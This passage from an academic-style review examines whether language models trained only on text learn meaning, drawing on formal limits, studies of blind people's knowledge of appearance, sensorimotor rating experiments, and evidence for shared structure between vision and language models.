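The method can fail when the value of an expression depends on context. The expressions *x* × *x* and 2 × *x* agree when *x* is 0 or 2 but not when it is 3. A learner may have to check infinitely many contexts to establish that two expressions always agree. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some languages of this kind no program can emulate meaning, even with unlimited text and correct answers to all its questions about equality.

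Natural languages have many expressions whose value depends on context, such as "here" and "my dog". But the proof shows only that exact emulation is impossible for some context-dependent languages. It doesn't rule out a learner that gets nearly every English sentence right. Even the positive result is of limited use for grounding, because a learner can represent "puppy" and "young dog" identically, and so have learned that they are equivalent, without knowing anything about what either looks like.

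### How much one utterance can reveal

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask how well a listener can recover what a speaker means from the words alone. They call the intended meaning *M*, the utterance *U* and the context *C*. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance, measured in bits, has two parts:

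*H*(*M* | *U*) = *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) + *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*)

The first part is what remains unclear even in context, which Cheng and Cotterell assume is usually little. The second is what the context would clear up. If there are *K* possible meanings, the chance *p* that a listener without the context chooses the right one obeys

*p* ≤ 1 − [*H*(*M* | *U*) − *h*(*p*)] / log₂(*K* − 1)

where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), the uncertainty about whether the guess is right.

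Suppose someone says "It needs a bath", and "it" is equally likely to mean the dog, the cat, the baby's doll or the car mat. The uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If *p* is 0.25, *h*(*p*) is 0.81, and the right-hand side is 1 − (2 − 0.81)/1.58, which is also 0.25. Without the context, no listener can do better than 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four equally likely things.

When some of the speaker's words are clearer than others, the formula can give a limit higher than any listener could reach. If the speaker names one of the four things half the time and says "it" the other half, the average uncertainty is 1 bit and the formula gives a limit of about 81%. The best possible listener would be right 62.5% of the time, by understanding every named thing and guessing correctly on a quarter of the uses of "it".

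Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on nearly 905,000 short subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun that the situation makes obvious, as in asking a friend "have chewing gum?" About a fifth of the subtitles left one out. A simple method was right 85% of the time by using the pronoun when it was there and guessing "I" when it wasn't. The theoretical ceiling was about 93%. Small decoders that worked from the internal states of six language and vision-language models stayed below the ceiling and did little better than the simple method. The vision-language models had no real advantage, since they received the words but not the scene.

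A second test used descriptions that people had given of one of three coloured squares so that a partner could pick it out. The six models again stayed below the ceiling, which was 70% for recovering the colour to within a set distance. All were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, but even a larger model could not exceed the true limit with the same information.

The theorem is sound, but the paper's title claims more than the theorem establishes. The ceiling applies to any listener who has only the utterance. Someone who has lived with dogs for 40 years could also do no better than 25% on hearing "It needs a bath" through a wall. Cheng and Cotterell's definition of context also includes the earlier conversation. If a person or a language model has read the previous sentence, and it was "The dog has been in the pond", they can make a much better guess. Text-only models learn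 from long documents, so they often have a good deal of context, although they still can't see the muddy dog.

The theorem also leaves open whether a listener's word "dog" has any connection to dogs in general, which was the subject of the octopus argument. It limits how often a listener can work out which dog someone means by "The dog needs a bath", which may require context.

### The same word for different things

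Much of the disagreement comes from people using "meaning" in different senses. A model's words could have meaning in some of these senses but not in others.

| Sense of "meaning" | What it would require for "dog" | Who emphasises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | The word or internal state is about dogs | Mandelkern and Linzen; Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Conceptual role | "Dog" relates to "pet", "bark" and "animal" much as it does for people | Piantadosi and Hill |
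| Speaker's intention | The speaker is trying to communicate something about a dog | Bender and Koller; Cheng and Cotterell |
| Connection to perception, beliefs and goals | The word brings to mind how dogs look and helps the speaker get things done | Lake and Murphy |
| Ability to act | The learner can recognise dogs and do the right things with them | Harnad |

In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad notes that it feels like something to understand "the cat is on the mat". He thinks language models lack this feeling, but admits that nobody knows why a robot with all of a person's abilities would need it.

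Separating these senses resolves some apparent conflicts. Lake and Murphy could be right that a model's "dog" lacks much of what the word has for a person, even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that it refers to dogs. Harnad's disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière is substantive, because both sides address what connects a word to its referent but disagree about whether the learner must be able to act on the referent.

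The 2022 survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, combined several of these senses in one question. It asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The even split may partly reflect different readings of "understand", since someone who had conceptual role in mind could easily agree, while someone thinking of Harnad's robot would have to disagree. The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed a good deal since.

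In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) proposes to make the question more empirical. Whether a model has symbols or grounding depends on its internal representations, which researchers don't yet know enough about. Pavlick therefore considers it premature to rule models out because they appear to lack either one. Piantadosi and Hill similarly argue that researchers can find out what a model's states mean only by examining how they relate to each other.

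Studying representations can directly test some of these positions. If a model's states for colours or animals had nothing like the structure of human concepts, Piantadosi and Hill's case would be much weaker. If changing a state that tracks some fact also changed the model's answers about that fact, this would be evidence that the model meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition, but showing that it meets the second would still require its training history. No such finding would persuade Harnad, because a text-only model would still be unable to interact with the things its words refer to, such as dogs.

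## What models trained only on text know about the perceived world

Researchers can test how much a text-only model can learn about the look, sound and feel of dogs. It is harder to test whether the model can mean anything by "dog", because the answer depends partly on what counts as meaning. The closest human comparison is with people born blind, who have never seen a dog but talk about dogs with people who have.

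### What blind people know about how animals look

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Each person sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often each group put them in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. They also scored how easily sighted people could put each feature into words. The score rises when people use few words and choose the same ones.

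| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which sighted people describe most easily. If they mainly remembered descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 30% thought elephants do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted people chose the parrot.

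Colour is hard to infer in this way, because animals as different as swans, sheep and polar bears are all white. Blind people have to learn such facts one at a time, and some do. In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli. Kim and colleagues recount that she knew that people can perceive colour only with their eyes, and that her dog was golden.

People who know an object's colour don't always use it to classify the object. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in an earlier study could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. Animals may also be an unusually hard test, because *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people share much of their knowledge of objects and differ most on animals.

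Blind people can reason about the appearance of manufactured objects by considering what the maker wanted. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours objects were likely to have. Both groups gave a fairy-tale book more colours than an instruction manual, and one blind participant explained that colours catch a child's attention. Blind people's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with the mean answers of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people.

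These results show that someone can learn a great deal about appearance without sight, but they don't show that text alone is enough. A blind person may have stroked a dog and heard it bark, so the words in a description already connect to that person's experience.

### Finding models that have learned only from text

Hauptman and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4, which they describe as trained only on text. Its answers had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of individual people, blind or sighted. However, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) says the company pre-trained GPT-4 on text and images. The version in the experiment took only text as input, but it may have learned about colourful books from pictures. Its explanations don't settle this. It justified an answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen", but it could have learned that phrase from people's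 writing.

Older word embeddings give a cleaner test because they are trained only on text. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan used algorithms that learn an embedding for each word by predicting the words around it. They measured the distances between the embeddings of the animal names from Kim's experiment. Both groups had tended to sort animals with similar embeddings into the same piles, though the embeddings reflected colour much less than shape. The distances between each animal's name and the words "scales", "skin", "fur" and "feathers" also predicted its covering better than chance.

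Lewis and colleagues therefore thought that Kim's team had dismissed language too soon as a source of visual knowledge. In a published reply, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) argued that a model would also learn appearance from text better if it made inferences, for instance from lions having fur to bears having it. The two views are compatible, because Lewis and colleagues found that the embeddings also contain information about which animals are related, which a blind person would need for such an inference. The experiment can't show whether people use this information as the algorithms do.

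Text also carries some looser associations. Many people born blind associate colours with the same adjectives as sighted people do, such as blue with cold. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan found these associations in word statistics too (*How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, 2021).

Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared language models' embeddings of colour words with a map of how different the colours look to people, and found that the two arrangements partly corresponded. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave models text descriptions of small grids with a few examples of a word such as "left", then tested them on related words such as "right". The largest model, GPT-3, could often apply what it had learned to the new word, while smaller models had difficulty. A model could therefore learn from text how direction words relate to each other and need only a few examples to connect them to a particular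 grid, although the grids in this study were themselves text.

### Rating smells, tastes and movements

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings covered, for example, how pleasant a word is, how strongly people experience a flower through smell, and how much they experience it through arm or leg movements.

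To judge the models, the researchers first measured how closely one person's ratings matched another's. They then counted the features on which they found no clear evidence that a model's ratings matched people's less closely than people's ratings matched each other.

| Model | Images in training | General features, out of 7 | Senses, out of 6 | Movements, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
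| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The general features include pleasantness, size and how easy something is to imagine. Both text-only models reached the human benchmark on some of these, but not on any of the sensory or movement features. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were.

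GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that people's ratings link to vision, and the strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM, the figure was 26%. This suggests that training on images helped, but the models in each pair also differ in other ways. On taste, GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations below the human benchmark and GPT-4 only 0.05. People's ratings for taste are almost unrelated to their ratings for vision, so something other than images must have contributed to that gain. Gemini, which was also trained on images, still missed the benchmark on every sense.

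A poor rating may also reflect difficulty with the rating task. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a text-only model because it can also process images. Its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight correlated at −0.08 with human ratings. After further training on human ratings of English words, its ratings on an evaluation set had correlations above 0.8 with human ratings for seven of 11 features.

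That training gave the model only numbers, with no new sights or smells. Training on Dutch ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses also improved the model's English ratings, even those for movements. Training on the same kind of information in question-and-answer form helped much less. The model may have had relevant knowledge that it couldn't express on the scale, or it may have learned from the examples how to work out ratings for similar words. Either way, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge of a sense, and a model can score high without having that sense.

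### What text training contributes before the first picture

Researchers can avoid doubts about a model's earlier training by training it themselves. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text before connecting them to a vision encoder. The models had between 340 million and 13 billion parameters and learned from up to 100 billion tokens of web text. All of them then received the same training with images, on a million captioned pictures and 3.5 million instructions with or without pictures, so the researchers could measure the effect of the earlier text.

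More text generally led to better answers about pictures, but the effect varied with the task. On questions that required reading charts or words in an image, model size mattered much more than the amount of text.

The kind of text mattered too. Han and colleagues trained 16 models of the same size, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as law, food or computer code. On tests that included counting objects and judging their positions in space, the best models scored above 42%. These models were trained either on text with a lot of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or on text with many visual descriptions, such as writing about the arts and food. In further experiments, a small amount of text about the visible world was crucial, but adding more soon stopped helping, while reasoning text continued to help in larger proportions.

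These models must have learned something useful for vision from text, though not necessarily what a dog looks like. A model that has learned to count and compare from computer code can apply those skills once an encoder supplies the objects. Han and colleagues found that the ability to perceive details depended more on the vision encoder and the training with images. They also found that models can exploit language to answer visual questions, so part of the improvement may come from better guesses. Testing the models without the pictures would help measure how much.

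*A failure of Imagination* (2026) tested whether learning to process images affects how well a model solves problems written in text. It compared text-only models with versions of them that had also learned to process images. Each problem described two kinds of shape in text, and a model got a point only if it counted both correctly. The vision-trained models did about as well as the text-only ones, and both did far worse than models given the same problems as pictures. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to the score.

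A text-only model may therefore fail this test for reasons that pictures alone don't remove. The LLaVA comparison is less informative, because LLaVA scored only 6% with the pictures and so had little visual skill to transfer. It scored 7% on the text version, and the language model it was built from scored 9%.

### Matching words to things with no paired examples

When Han and colleagues added vision to their models, the captions supplied the pairs of pictures and words. A learner may not need such pairs. In 2020 Brett Roads and Bradley Love suggested that it could match words to things by comparing the relationships among the words with those among the things.

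Suppose a text-only system has learned how different "dog", "wolf" and "car" are in meaning, based on how people use the words. A separate vision system has sorted pictures into three kinds, A, B and C, and measured how different they look. Neither system has any data linking the words to the kinds.

| Distance in text | | Distance in vision | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog–wolf | 1 | A–B | 1.1 |
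| dog–car | 4 | A–C | 4.2 |
| wolf–car | 5 | B–C | 4.8 |

For each possible matching, we add up the differences between the text distances and the corresponding visual distances. If *t*ᵢⱼ is the distance between words *i* and *j*, and π(*i*) is the kind of picture matched to word *i*, the total error is

*E*(π) = Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ⱼ₎ |*t*ᵢⱼ − *v*(π(*i*), π(*j*))|

where the sum covers each pair of words once. There are six possible matchings:

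| Dog | Wolf | Car | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | C | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| B | A | C | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| A | C | B | 3.2 + 2.9 + 0.2 = 6.3 |
| B | C | A | 3.8 + 2.9 + 0.8 = 7.5 |
| C | A | B | 3.2 + 0.8 + 3.9 = 7.9 |
| C | B | A | 3.8 + 0.2 + 3.9 = 7.9 |

The smallest error matches "dog" to A, "wolf" to B and "car" to C. If A does contain the pictures of dogs, the learner has found the right answer without seeing any captions. The car was easy to identify because it is far from the other two in both systems. Telling dogs from wolves depended on a smaller difference in distance, since dogs are closer to cars than wolves are.

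Without that difference, the method can't determine which animal is which. Suppose the text puts "car" at a distance of 4.5 from both animals and the visual distances stay the same. Matching "dog" to A now gives an error of 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.7, and swapping the two animals gives the same total because the text distances are symmetrical.

A fourth word can break the tie. Suppose "cat" is 2 from "dog" and 3.5 from "wolf" in text, while pictures of cats are 2.1 from A and 3.3 from B. Correctly matching "dog" with A and "wolf" with B adds an error of 0.3 for these distances, while swapping them adds 2.7. The distance between cats and cars doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same error to both matchings. A single labelled picture of a dog would also break the tie.

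More words give a learner more clues but also more wrong matchings to rule out. Three words can be matched in six ways and ten words in more than 3.6 million, so a learner can't try every matching for a vocabulary of thousands. With hundreds of animals, many wrong matchings will differ only slightly from the right one, and small errors in the distances may make one of them look better.

The two systems must also measure roughly the same thing. Text puts "dog" near "leash" because people mention them together, but a dog doesn't look like a leash. In the BabyView recordings, word statistics matched adults' judgments of relatedness better than the picture-trained model did. But Frank and colleagues found that the picture-trained model still helped predict those judgments after they controlled for word statistics, so vision added information that the words lacked.

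In Coelho Mollo and Millière's mirror-image case, more text can't determine which direction is "left" and which is "right". Patel and Pavlick's model did not have this problem, because it received an example.

### Do vision and language models come to share one structure?

Matching text and vision without paired examples can work on a large scale only if the two arrange things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that they increasingly do. Their Platonic representation hypothesis, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains it, is that networks trained on different kinds of data converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. They named it after Plato because, under the hypothesis, text and images are like different shadows of the same world.

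The usual test takes a set of pictures with captions:

1. A vision model produces an embedding for each picture, and a language model produces one for each caption.
2. For each picture, the tester finds the *k* most similar pictures in the vision model.
3. For its caption, the tester finds the *k* most similar captions in the language model.
4. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two lists have in common.

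For *N* pairs, with *V*ᵢ as the picture's neighbours and *T*ᵢ as the caption's, the score is

*m* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*V*ᵢ ∩ *T*ᵢ| / *k*

If three of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a dog on a beach have captions among the ten nearest to the dog picture's caption, that pair contributes 0.3 to the score. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues ran this test in November 2026 (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*) with vision models that had learned without captions and more than 20 language models from families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They class all of these as models of a single kind of data, but do not check each one's training text. On photographs with good captions, the best pairs of a vision model and a language model scored above 0.3, while pairs of two vision models or two language models scored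 about 0.5. Vision and language models therefore share far more structure than expected by chance, but clearly less than models of the same kind do.

The best pairs scored higher than CLIP, whose two encoders OpenAI trained together. CLIP scored 0.317 on COCO and 0.292 on a set with longer captions. Its training may help explain this, because it rewards CLIP for putting each picture near its own caption but doesn't require the two to have the same neighbours. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model trained on both pictures and text, scored 0.407 and 0.445 on the same two sets.

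Most of what the models share lies in their later layers. It can also be represented with few numbers, since the score hardly fell when Herbst and colleagues reduced the language models' embeddings from between 1,536 and 5,120 numbers to about 100.

### Objections to the shared-structure claim

The original evidence included a trend in which stronger language models were more similar to vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that this trend weakens for newer models. In one example, a vision model and a language model each had to find the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car. The vision model chose a car in the same pose, while the language model chose a caption about the same model of car, whatever its pose. Both answers are sensible, but they use different kinds of similarity. The paper compares the result to overlapping worlds, each belonging to a different creature. It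 also finds that neither stronger language models nor richer captions remove this difference.

Herbst and colleagues think poor captions hid part of the trend. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between a language model's score on a broad knowledge test and its similarity to a vision model was 0.46. With detailed captions that people wrote for the purpose, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after a language model cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematics problems showed no such relationship. These findings don't contradict the example of the car, because similarity can rise with a model's ability and still stay well below 0.5.

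Scores also depend on the size of the picture collection. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog may be the other dogs and a few wolves. In a collection with thousands of dogs, the models would have to agree about breed, pose or background to pick the same ten. Herbst and colleagues report that scores fall when the collection grows and the number of neighbours stays at ten, but hold steady when the number of neighbours grows in proportion. The models therefore agree better about broad groups than about fine detail.

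Other measures give a different result. CKA, for example, compares the similarities between all the items at once, including distant ones. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that, after a correction for chance, the trend with model size largely disappears for such measures but remains for the nearest-neighbour score. Gröger and colleagues (2026) therefore proposed a narrower, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models share local neighbourhoods but not necessarily the layout of the whole space. That would make it harder to match words to pictures without paired examples. The learner could tell that "dog" and "wolf" belong together, but would have less information about which of the many close pairs of pictures they correspond to.

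CKA can also give high scores to networks that have learned nothing. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random starting weights scored 0.864 for similarity to each other, while trained ones scored 0.612. Networks of the same design process their input in similar ways even before training, so similarity scores need to be compared with those of untrained networks. These results cover only language models, so they don't show that the overlap between vision and text comes merely from the networks' design.

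The strongest recent evidence for a shared structure comes from changing a model's internal activity. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction inside a model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. It reports that these directions mostly match across vision and language models after a rotation, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's representation of one region of an image, the model named a different object in that region.

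So a direction learned from text can replace a visual one. But the researchers fitted the rotation on a subset of words that they had already matched, so it isn't an example of matching without pairs. The vision-language model had also learned from text, which may account for some of the agreement.

### What a shared structure can show about reference

The nearest-neighbour test uses captions to identify which text belongs to which picture. A high score therefore shows that two arrangements agree once someone has matched them correctly, but not that a learner could have found the matching. A few pairs may be enough for a learner to find it, however. Herbst and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who connected separately trained vision and language models with a small network and limited paired data, and got better results than CLIP.

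Piantadosi and Hill locate much of meaning in the relations among concepts, so on their view even a partial match with vision is good evidence that a text-only model has learned some of what "dog" means. The match also supports Søgaard's view that text contains clues to reference. But similar structure alone can't make an internal state represent dogs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a further criterion for what fixes a representation's content, and that without one, a chance correlation may be mistaken for a real representation.

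Suppose lifelike robots had replaced every dog before anyone took a photograph or wrote a caption. The pictures and sentences could be the same, and so could the structure that the models share, but the word "dog" would refer to robots. A vision model would be no better than a text-only model at detecting the difference. To say that "dog" refers to animals for a model trained in our world and to robots for a model trained in that one, we would need to consider more than the structure, such as where the pictures and sentences came from or what each system can do with the things themselves.
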